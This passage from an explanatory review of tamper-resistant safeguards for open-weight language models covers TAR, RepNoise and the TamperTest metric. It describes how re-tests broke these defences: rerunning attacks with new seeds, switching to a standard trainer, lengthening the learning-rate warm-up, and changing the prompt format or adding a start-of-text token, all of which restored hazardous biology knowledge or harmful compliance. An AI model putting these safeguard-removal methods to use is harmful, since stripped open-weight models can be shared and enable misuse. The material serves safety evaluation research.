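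Some of the attacks should be new to the defender. A test of TAR that used only the simulated attacks from its training would provide little evidence of how well it resists others. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, while those in the test last 500, and some of the test attacks use optimizers, fine-tuning methods or hazardous text that were not used to build the safeguard.

Test results can depend heavily on whether the safeguard was trained against the attack being tested. One attack combined harmless text and biology text in a single run. When Tamirisa and colleagues left the short version of this attack out of the safeguard's training, the full-length version raised the model's WMDP accuracy to 58.7%. When they included it, accuracy after the same attack was 29.7%. They had also added some attacks to their tests after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. That is a good way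 to improve a safeguard, but an attack used to develop it no longer tests how well it resists unfamiliar attacks.

Qi, Wei and colleagues therefore ask for "adaptive" attacks, which the tester designs against a specific safeguard after studying how it works. Hossain and colleagues partly automate the search by having software try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. No tester can try every configuration, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which ones a good test needs and which are redundant.

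### Repeating the runs

Two runs of the same configuration can end differently because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and testers repeat each attack with several seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues used three, so their biosecurity test of one safeguard took 78 runs, or about 39,000 steps.

Three runs can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that it fails in all three runs is 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that it fails in five runs is still 33%. Averaging over seeds, as Tamirisa and colleagues did, makes a safeguard look stronger than it would be against a real attacker, who can keep trying and use the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues broke two published safeguards partly by rerunning the original attacks with new seeds.

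### Why one score at the end is not enough

Many tests measure a model only before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this treats a safeguard that lasts 400 steps like one that fails at step 50, if both have failed by the end. Measuring only before and after also makes studies hard to compare. When O'Brien and colleagues listed earlier fine-tuning attacks, they could give the number of steps in each full run, which is different from the number the attack needed to succeed.

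A test with one measurement at the end can also miss a failure if the scores go up and down during the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed saw temporary recoveries in the models they tested. An attacker can save a copy of the weights at any step, so a model that gives harmful help at step 200 has failed even if it is safe again by step 500.

TamperTest is a software framework that measures the model throughout the attack. At each step t where it takes a measurement, the score is

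score(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is one minus the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that many people answer wrongly) and ARC (science questions). Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two so that a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. With a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1, the average would be 0.5, but the product is 0.09.

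The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under the curve of these scores over a run of T steps:

TRI = ∫ score(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divided the area by T, which makes it an average score over the run. They multiply safety by capability before taking the area. Taking the areas first would reward a model that was safe at one time and capable at another but never both at once.

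Here is an invented example with three models, each measured every 100 steps. All start with a safety of 0.75, which corresponds to guessing on WMDP, and a capability of 0.60. Each cell shows safety × capability = score.

| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
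| 200 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an estimate of the area. Each interval contributes 100 times the average of the scores at its two ends. For model A, four intervals contribute 45 each and the last contributes 100 × (0.45 + 0.21) / 2 = 33, for a total of 213. For model B, the first interval contributes 33 and the other four contribute 21 each, for a total of 117. Dividing by 500 steps gives 0.43 for A and 0.23 for B, even though both models finish with the same score.

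Model C ends with the highest safety score, 0.75 compared with 0.35 for the others, but only because the attack has destroyed its general ability and it now scores at chance on every test. Its area is about 107, or 0.21 per step, the lowest of the three.

Whether C should rank last depends on how one resolves the disagreement about capability after an attack. Under the capability limit of Hossain and colleagues, this attack on C would not count because it left the attacker with a useless model. Under TRI, the same collapse counts against the model. The capability limit seems more relevant for someone worried about misuse, though one collapse is weak evidence of a good safeguard because a gentler attack might have avoided it. For a company that wants to adapt the model, the collapse is a real problem.

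The area also gives a safeguard credit for delaying failure. But an attacker who can run 500 steps gets the same result from A as from B, so for that attacker A's only advantage is the compute needed for the 300 or more extra steps it lasted. The step at which safety first fell would be more useful than the area for measuring this advantage. Measurements every 100 steps can locate that step only roughly, since A might have failed at step 401 or at step 499.

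### What TamperTest found

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, including three with defences designed to withstand attacks: latent adversarial training (LAT), representation rerouting and TAR. They ran four attacks on each model, each with 500 steps of full fine-tuning. Three attacks used different kinds of biology text, and the fourth switched from harmless to harmful text partway through. With a batch size of 8, each attack covered 4,000 examples, an eighth as many as most of the 500-step attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues.

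| Model | Defence against tampering | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

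TAR came last because of its low capability, which averaged only 0.144 over the run. (Its TRI is 0.161 elsewhere in the same paper, which would still be the lowest.) Its average safety of 0.917 is implausibly high, because it means that the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right, far fewer than it would by guessing. The most likely explanation is that it often failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring software could read. Hossain and colleagues similarly found, when they tested a TAR model before any attack, that part of the drop in its MMLU-Pro score came from ignoring the requested answer format. Counting every accuracy below 25% as 25% would stop a model from earning safety points this way.

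The top of the table is harder to interpret. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini may rank first because of its high-quality synthetic training data, but the experiment doesn't test this. Like most of the other models, Phi-3-Mini has no special defence against tampering, so the attacks had no removed knowledge to restore. For these models, the measure mainly reflects how much biology a model knows compared with everything else. If an unprotected model gets the same share p of questions right on the biology test and on the general tests, its score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls as the model improves beyond that. This may partly explain why Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link between a model's size and its TRI.

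The multiple-choice biology questions may also be a poor test of two of the three defences. Hossain and colleagues test the published LAT and rerouting versions of Llama 3 8B as refusal safeguards, and the questions don't show whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The small differences in the table are also unreliable. The LAT model is 0.005 ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, which served as the undefended baseline even though the defended models derive from Llama 3. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the batch size from 8 to 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, its TRI fell by 0.022, more than four times that lead. They also used only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives each accuracy a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. They conclude that the rankings are stable, which seems right for gaps as large as the one between Phi-3-Mini and TAR, but the order of the models ranked third to fifth means very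 little.

### The average and the worst case

TRI averages over the steps of a run and over the four attacks, so a model can get a good score even if one attack breaks it quickly. Whether that is a problem depends on what the test is for.

Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish between average-case safety and worst-case security. Average-case safety is about whether a typical user who adapts the model will accidentally remove its safeguards. Averaging over benign fine-tuning runs can measure this if the runs resemble what users really do. Worst-case security is about whether any adversary can remove the safeguards on purpose, so the result that matters is the most successful attack.

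Testers can't answer either question well by averaging over a list of deliberate attacks, because the average depends on how many versions of each attack they include. Qi, Wei and colleagues give TAR as an example. The first version of the TAR study used 28 attack configurations and reported the mean result in its main table. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, the type of attack that got past the safeguard. As an invented example, suppose that 26 attacks leave WMDP accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The mean is 31%, which is close to guessing, even though either of those two attacks recovers most of the knowledge.

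The case for reporting the maximum is even stronger for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who has fine-tuned a model for harmful use can share it with others. A single success can therefore put the model in many people's hands, even if the other 26 attempts fail.

Like the worst result of a prompt search, the maximum score across attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and a study with more attacks will tend to find a higher one. Chance can also inflate it. Suppose that 26 attacks all fail, and the model guesses on 100 four-choice questions after each one. The scores will scatter around 25% with a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest will typically be around 34%, which looks like a partial recovery. Testers can guard against this by retesting the highest-scoring attack on new questions.

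Hossain and colleagues report the highest StrongREJECT score from any attack and the average over the malicious ones. They read the average as a sign of how much an attacker might have to search for an effective method. The gap between two models can depend on which figure is used. Qwen3-4B, which was trained further from its base version, averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the base version. Their highest scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. An attacker who picked a method at random would on average do noticeably worse against Qwen3-4B, but one who tried them all would get nearly as much harmful help from it as from the base version.

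## What did the first safeguard built to survive hundreds of steps achieve?

In 2023, training on 100 or fewer harmful examples was enough to remove Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals. A year later, Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a safeguard meant to withstand far more training. In the final version of their study, most attacks run for 500 steps with 64 examples per step, or 32,000 examples in all. Dahlgren and Muhamed later chose the same number of steps for TamperTest, and Hossain and colleagues included TAR in their comparison of defences.

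The idea of training a model so that later harmful training fails is a little older. In November 2022, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models". They largely prevented BERT, a small language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, from learning to identify people's gender, while it remained good at classifying their professions. They used meta-learning, which trains a model to account for how it will respond to further training.

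A chat model is harder to safeguard than BERT, which only had to choose between two labels. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 possible tokens at every position, and an attacker can train it on any text.

### How TAR trains a model

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which may be fragile. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random direction to each token and trains the model until its activations on hazardous text line up with those directions. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on harmless text to protect the model's other abilities.

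The main phase then repeats the following round 750 times:

1. The software copies the current weights and picks a simulated attack. For biosecurity there are six, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates.
2. It fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At regular points during the attack, for example every fourth step, it tests the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text and works out which change to the weights would make the attack less successful.
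4. It works out which change to the original weights would best preserve the model's performance on harmless text.
5. It discards the copy and updates the original weights once, using a weighted sum of the two changes. This is one step of the outer loop.

Using the intermediate points saves a lot of computing. A 64-step attack passes through the weights that a shorter attack with the same settings would have reached, so one run can replace many shorter ones. Still, 750 rounds require 48,000 steps of simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors for a model with eight billion weights, and they list the computing needed for larger models among the method's limitations.

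In symbols, TAR looks for the weights w that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L_TR(a(w)) over simulated attacks a) + λ₂ × L_retain(w).

L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when an attack has gone badly for the attacker. L_retain protects general ability. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For a passage x of harmless text,

L_retain(w) = next-token loss on x + ‖h(x; w) − h(x; w₀)‖²,

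where h stands for the model's activations and w₀ for its weights before the main phase. The second term penalises the model when its activations on harmless text drift from where they started.

The third step in the list involves a shortcut. TAR measures the loss at the attacked weights a(w) but has to update the original weights w, so it needs to know how a(w) changes when w does. For an attack that consists of one plain step with learning rate η,

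a(w) = w − η∇L(w), so da/dw = I − ηH,

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. With eight billion weights, H has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can avoid writing them all out, but it would still have to work backwards through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, a(w) = w + Δ. Then da/dw is simply I, and if raising some weight a little would hurt the attacker at the end of the attack, TAR raises that weight at the start. This ignores the fact that an attack from a slightly different starting point would take a slightly different path.

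### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's own loss

An obvious choice for L_TR is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. Fine-tuning on a text lowers the model's cross-entropy on that text, −log p(correct next token), so the defender could train for a high cross-entropy after the attack, as Henderson and colleagues' method does. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss was low again at later steps, so the attack was only briefly delayed.

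TAR maximises the entropy of the model's predictions instead:

entropy = −Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over every token i in the vocabulary.

Entropy is highest when the model gives all tokens the same probability. For Llama 3 the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76.

A made-up vocabulary of four words shows how maximising cross-entropy differs from maximising entropy. Suppose the correct next word is "cell". One model gives "cell" a probability of 0.01, one wrong word 0.97 and the other two 0.01 each, so its cross-entropy is 4.6 and its entropy is 0.17. A second model gives each word 0.25, so its cross-entropy and entropy are both 1.39. A defender who maximises cross-entropy therefore prefers the first model, which is confidently wrong, while one who maximises entropy prefers the second.

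With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues say they chose this loss to flatten the attacker's loss at a high level, which raising only its starting point wouldn't do. Perhaps a confidently wrong model still distinguishes one hazardous passage from another, and a few steps of training are enough to attach the right words to those distinctions. The experiments don't test this. The comparison used a capped version of the cross-entropy loss, so the result can't be explained entirely by the simpler idea that cross-entropy can grow without limit and so rewards an extreme value at a single step.

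The flattening lasted well beyond 64 steps. In an early version of the study, the team ran a 1,000-step attack on biology text that TAR had not trained on. The attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and never went below 7, a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack overcame LLMU, another unlearning method, in under 20 steps. When the team varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer ones tended to produce a higher and longer plateau in the attacker's loss.

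A plateau like this is evidence that one kind of attack stops making progress. The knowledge may still be in the model, and an attack that moves the weights in a different direction might not plateau.

### Results for hazardous knowledge

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with separate TAR models for biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to language models as MLAC-AR, and a method for small image models as SOPHON-AR. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding related subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP.

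| Method | Subject | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks (average) | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Biosecurity | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| TAR | Chemistry | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |
| TAR | Cybersecurity | 23.6% | 28.6% | 60.7% |
| MLAC-AR | Biosecurity | 31.2% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| MLAC-AR | Chemistry | 29.9% | 33.6% | 47.8% |
| MLAC-AR | Cybersecurity | 26.6% | 35.1% | 36.0% |
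| SOPHON-AR | Biosecurity | 24.0% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| SOPHON-AR | Chemistry | 26.2% | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| SOPHON-AR | Cybersecurity | 24.6% | 30.4% | 24.4% |

The biosecurity result is the most informative because the undefended model scored highest on that subject, at 70.5%. RMU's average after the attacks was 64.9%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the attacked RMU model had 88% of the undefended model's score and the attacked TAR model had 22%. TAR was a large improvement over RMU, at least on average over the attacks that the team chose.

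In cybersecurity, the undefended model scored only 46.4%, so even if the safeguard had failed completely, the score would have risen by little more than 20 points. TAR still did better than four other unlearning methods, ending at 29.5% in the early version of the study, while the others ended between 39% and 41%. In chemistry, TAR's average was slightly lower after the attacks than before, which is probably noise.

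After the attacks, SOPHON-AR has a lower biosecurity score than TAR, but its general accuracy is close to that of random guessing, so nobody would want to use the model.

TAR considerably reduced the models' general accuracy. The biosecurity model fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, losing 30% of its margin over guessing, and the cybersecurity model fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. The abstract's phrase "preserving benign capabilities" is generous for losses of this size, though the paper acknowledges a trade-off. A developer can adjust that trade-off by changing λ₁. In the early version of the study, setting λ₁ to 4 gave a general accuracy of 54.9% and an average biosecurity score after attacks of 31.3%, while setting it to 1 gave 62.5% and 40.8%.

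### What each part of the method contributes

In the early version, Tamirisa and colleagues also removed one part of TAR at a time and repeated the biosecurity test.

| Version of TAR | General accuracy | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Without simulated attacks | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Without the initial safeguard | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
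| Without the penalty on drifting activations | 49.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |

Random Mapping alone lowered the biology score almost to the level of guessing, but it was nearly as easy to undo as other unlearning methods. A model trained against simulated attacks without Random Mapping retained a fair amount of biology knowledge, and real attacks didn't raise its score. So Random Mapping seems to cause most of the drop in score, and the simulated attacks mainly keep the score from rising again. The penalty on drifting activations preserved about five points of general accuracy.

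People download open-weight models partly to adapt them, so a safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat much of the purpose. To test whether TAR models could still learn harmless material, the team trained two of them on economics texts for 800 steps. The biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. The cybersecurity model's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its WMDP score rose by about one point.

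These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The learning rate was a tenth of the lowest one in the simulated biosecurity attacks, and economics has little to do with biology or hacking. Some of the gain may also come from repairing damage done by TAR, which the experiment can't rule out because it has no undefended model for comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a company could adapt a TAR model for medical research.

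### A much weaker result for refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to try to protect a refusal safeguard. Here, the simulated attacker trains the model on the worse answers from a public set of human preference data. For L_TR, they used the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still gives refusals a higher probability than harmful answers, relative to the original model. They ran 100 rounds of this training, then 100 steps of ordinary instruction training to recover some general ability.

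Five attacks each made ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. That comes to about 170 steps for four attacks and 340 for the fifth, which used smaller batches. The team then ran a fixed set of HarmBench jailbreak prompts on each altered model. MT-Bench scores conversational ability out of 10.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning (average) | MT-Bench before attacks |
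|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| R2D2 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |

R2D2 trains a model against automatically generated jailbreak prompts. R2D2 and RepNoise used different base models from the other three, so their scores are less directly comparable.

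Representation rerouting is the clearest example of how badly a prompt test can mislead. It was by far the best defence against jailbreaks before fine-tuning and the worst of the five afterwards, so anyone who chose an open-weight model by its jailbreak score would have picked the one that fine-tuning damaged most.

After fine-tuning, TAR resisted jailbreaks better than the other safeguards tested, but nearly two-thirds of attempts still succeeded, only 8.6 percentage points fewer than with ordinary refusal training. Before fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against TAR more than twice as often as against the ordinary model. A developer who used TAR in this form would make the released model easier to misuse for people who don't fine-tune it, and only slightly harder for those who do. Tamirisa and colleagues say they weren't trying to lower the success rate before tampering, and suggest combining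 TAR with a safeguard such as representation rerouting in future work.

The safeguard did much better against simulated attacks during training than against the real attacks, so the training results were a poor guide. By the end of the 100 rounds, the model preferred refusals to harmful answers almost every time, even after a simulated attack. The measure may explain part of the gap, because a model can prefer a given refusal to a given harmful answer and still write a harmful answer of its own. The real attacks also used different data and ran for longer.

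### The weaknesses that its developers found

LoRA attacks got past TAR's biosecurity safeguard, which had been trained only against simulated attacks that used full fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was weaker against attacks with learning rates not used in its training.

Tamirisa and colleagues thought that future work could easily fix the weakness to LoRA attacks by including them in the training, as they had done with the attack that mixed harmless and hazardous text. That precedent gives their view some support, but the defender has to think of each attack before releasing the weights, because nobody can patch a copy that has already been downloaded. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and they recommend it as a supplement to other measures.

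### From "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on August 1, 2024, and the fourth on February 10, 2025. The early abstract stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The tests behind this claim used 28 attacks on the biosecurity model. Most ran for 1,000 steps, and two ran for 5,000 steps on hazardous text not used in TAR training.

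The team then found contamination in its data and released a retrained biosecurity model on October 14, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tamper-resistance*, a copy of the notes that accompany the project's code. In the abstract they published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote "hundreds of steps". They also replaced the statement that tamper resistance "is a tractable problem" with the more modest one that progress on it "is possible".

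In the early version of the paper, the biosecurity model averaged 31.3% on WMDP after attacks that mostly lasted 1,000 steps. In the final version, it averaged 35.2% after attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps, with almost the same general accuracy. The averages aren't strictly comparable because the two sets of attacks differ, but the later model apparently did slightly worse against attacks half as long. Even the smaller claim is based on attacks that TAR's developers selected, and Qi, Wei and colleagues found in their re-tests that such evaluations can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

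## Why did that resistance disappear when others repeated the tests?

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google published new tests of two safeguards. The team included Peter Henderson, who had proposed "self-destructing models" two years earlier, so it was not hostile to the idea of safeguards that resist fine-tuning. It attacked the model files the defenders had released, first with the defenders' code and then with its own. Small changes to the attacks broke both safeguards.

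One was TAR's biosecurity model, in both its original version (v1) and its retrained version (v2). The attacks below are on v2. The other was RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*. RepNoise trains a model to give harmful answers a low probability and to make its activations on harmful text resemble random noise in every layer. The aim is to leave nothing in the activations that fine-tuning could use to rebuild the harmful behaviour.

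Rosati and colleagues had fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, which at four examples per step comes to 250 or 2,500 steps. They then used a classifier to rate the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate and the amount of data, and the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13.

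### The same attacks with new random seeds

The RepNoise test code always presented the training examples in the same order and picked the model's most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues reproduced that result, then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

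They did the same with three attacks from the TAR study, each of which trains the model on biology text for 1,000 steps. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised WMDP biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs with each attack scored above 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. The biosecurity part has 1,273 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of only 1.4 points, and lucky guessing can't explain these results.

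The scores the defenders reported all fell within the range of the new runs. The defenders had measured their attacks correctly, but their results covered only part of a very wide range of scores.

Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the problem to a software library that had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, the attacks in their first tests presented examples in orders already used in the simulated attacks that trained TAR. After fixing the error, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for the first 500 steps in every run, but after that the results differed between runs. This is probably one reason they reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

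*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT thesis, found the same inconsistency. TAR did better than no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from some starting conditions and fail from others. Those failures offer little protection, because an attacker can try again. If a 1,000-step attack works one time in five, an attacker needs 5,000 steps on average, about a tenth of the simulated attack steps used to train TAR.

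### Standard training software

Rosati and colleagues had written their own trainer, the program that carries out fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a widely used one published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and kept the learning rates, data and batch size the same. The attacks then succeeded much more consistently, and the RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

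The custom trainer had a flaw that probably weakened the attack. Examples in a batch differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. A trainer should leave these tokens out of the loss, but the custom one included them, along with the words of the question. The simulated attacker therefore used part of each step to teach the model to predict padding. The flaw may not explain the whole difference, because Qi, Wei and colleagues also changed how the model chose its words when answering the test questions.

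They also found that about 75% of the test questions appeared in the examples that Rosati and colleagues had used both to train RepNoise and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack, so Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with 699 new test questions and up to 4,986 new attack examples. They again found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one.

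The standard trainer made attacks on TAR more reliable too.

### A longer warm-up

One of the three TAR attacks raised the learning rate from near zero over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. In the re-test, it succeeded only some of the time. Qi, Wei and colleagues lengthened this warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually. They kept the data, batch size, peak learning rate and number of steps the same, and the attack still used about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The new version succeeded consistently, even with the defenders' own code.

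Schedules of this kind are so common that an attacker could easily choose one without knowing the model had a safeguard, yet none of the 28 attacks in the first TAR study used this schedule.

### Why the original attacks had failed

To find out why such a small change mattered, Qi, Wei and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size during the attacks. With little or no warm-up, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, a problem known as gradient explosion, and the loss shot up. The researchers suspect that this changed the weights so drastically that the model stopped working properly. A broken model scores near 25% on WMDP, so the tester records a failed attack.

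TAR's training makes this outcome likely. Its tamper-resistance loss rewards high entropy after a simulated attack, and Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that a gradient explosion fits that goal. The training can therefore succeed without removing the knowledge, by finding weights from which ordinary fine-tuning fails. All six simulated attacks for biosecurity also started at the full learning rate, so the training never included an attack that started at a lower one.

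This would explain why general accuracy fell along with hazardous knowledge in the attacks that TAR withstood. It also fits Tamirisa and colleagues' observation that the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps during one of their attacks. They took this as a sign that the method was working as intended, but we would also expect it if the attack had broken the whole model.

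It is less certain how the large gradients disrupt training. All the attacks in the re-test used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient a thousand times larger doesn't produce an update a thousand times larger. But where the gradient is very steep, the loss often changes sharply over short distances, so even a normal-sized step can overshoot. Large gradients also stay in AdamW's running average for a long time, which makes later updates smaller. This might help explain why the loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps, though the re-test doesn't examine it.

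A longer warm-up avoids the problem because it keeps the first steps small. At step 10, a 30-step warm-up has reached a third of the full learning rate, while a 100-step warm-up has reached a tenth. With the longer warm-up, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to about zero. Some of that fall came from memorisation, since the attack went through its 6,046 passages more than ten times. The recovery on WMDP is better evidence that the attack worked, because WMDP consists of questions, whereas the attack trained on ordinary biology text.

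A failed attack may therefore show only that the tester ran it badly. If the loss shot up in the first few steps of an ordinary fine-tuning job, an engineer would assume the settings were wrong and try others, and a competent attacker would do the same. Testers can check their own runs for this early jump in loss. Trying the attack on an undefended model first helps find bugs such as the padding error, but it wouldn't have exposed the problem with TAR, because the gradients explode only in the defended model.

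Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the situation to research on adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. In that field, researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by adapting the attack a little or implementing it better.

TAR's developers could add a warm-up to the simulated attacks, as they did with the attack that mixes harmless and hazardous text. It is unclear whether repairs of this kind can ever be enough. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results that may narrow the range of workable safeguards, and recommends cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture instead.

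### Signs that the knowledge was still there

If a safeguard had erased a model's knowledge of a subject, training on something else shouldn't bring it back. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the TAR model only on the text its developers had wanted it to remember. With the longer warm-up, this training also restored much of the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

That text isn't completely unrelated, because Tamirisa and colleagues took it from a collection they had filtered for relevance to biology. But in some runs, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text can hardly teach a model about hacking, so the model must have had that knowledge all along.

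For v1 of the TAR model, the resistance disappeared when the prompt format changed, with no change to the weights. The standard WMDP test gives the model a question in plain text and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as the next token as its answer. v1 scored about 25% on this test. Qi, Wei and colleagues then put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template, the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. The model now mostly answered in sentences, so they had people or GPT-4o judge which option each answer matched. Accuracy rose above 45%, even though they counted every unclear answer as wrong.

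An even smaller change, adding one special token to the plain questions, raised v1's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%. The token marks the start of a text, and Llama models normally receive it, but the standard test leaves it out. Anyone who ran the model with ordinary chat software might therefore have got correct answers to questions it failed on the benchmark.

The knowledge that RepNoise was meant to remove came back easily too. Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely resumed answering harmful questions. One run used examples that give the model a new, completely obedient persona, and another used everyday instructions from the Alpaca data set that earlier researchers had selected because they weaken safeguards. Each run took about as much computing as the larger attacks in the original study. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could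 withstand similar attacks in their own tests, so this result also seems to depend on the settings.

Rosati and colleagues had offered direct evidence that the information was gone. Linear probes trained to tell harmful from harmless text by the model's activations did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is still there, in a form that such a simple classifier can't read, and the later recovery suggests that some of it remained.

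Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend two checks before anyone claims that a model has "unlearned" something: change the prompt format, and fine-tune the model on unrelated data. The first takes almost no effort and would have revealed the weakness in v1.

### Damage that the original tests missed

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured TAR's effect on general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran a wider set of tests. Lower scores are better in the last two rows.

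| Test | What it measures | Undefended model | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics with written solutions | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench | Compliance with harmful requests | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
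| HEx-PHI | Compliance with harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Performance drops moderately on MMLU but collapses on other tests, probably because an MMLU answer is a single letter, while a solution to a mathematics problem takes dozens of tokens, and a few bad ones early on can spoil the rest. On GSM8K, v2 often started sensibly and then drifted into a jumble of word fragments and pieces of code.

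These figures favor TAR. Its scores depended heavily on whether the prompt began with the start-of-text token, so Qi, Wei and colleagues tried both ways and kept the better result for each test. With the token, v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K and solved none of the programming problems. The token hardly changed the undefended model's scores on these two tests.

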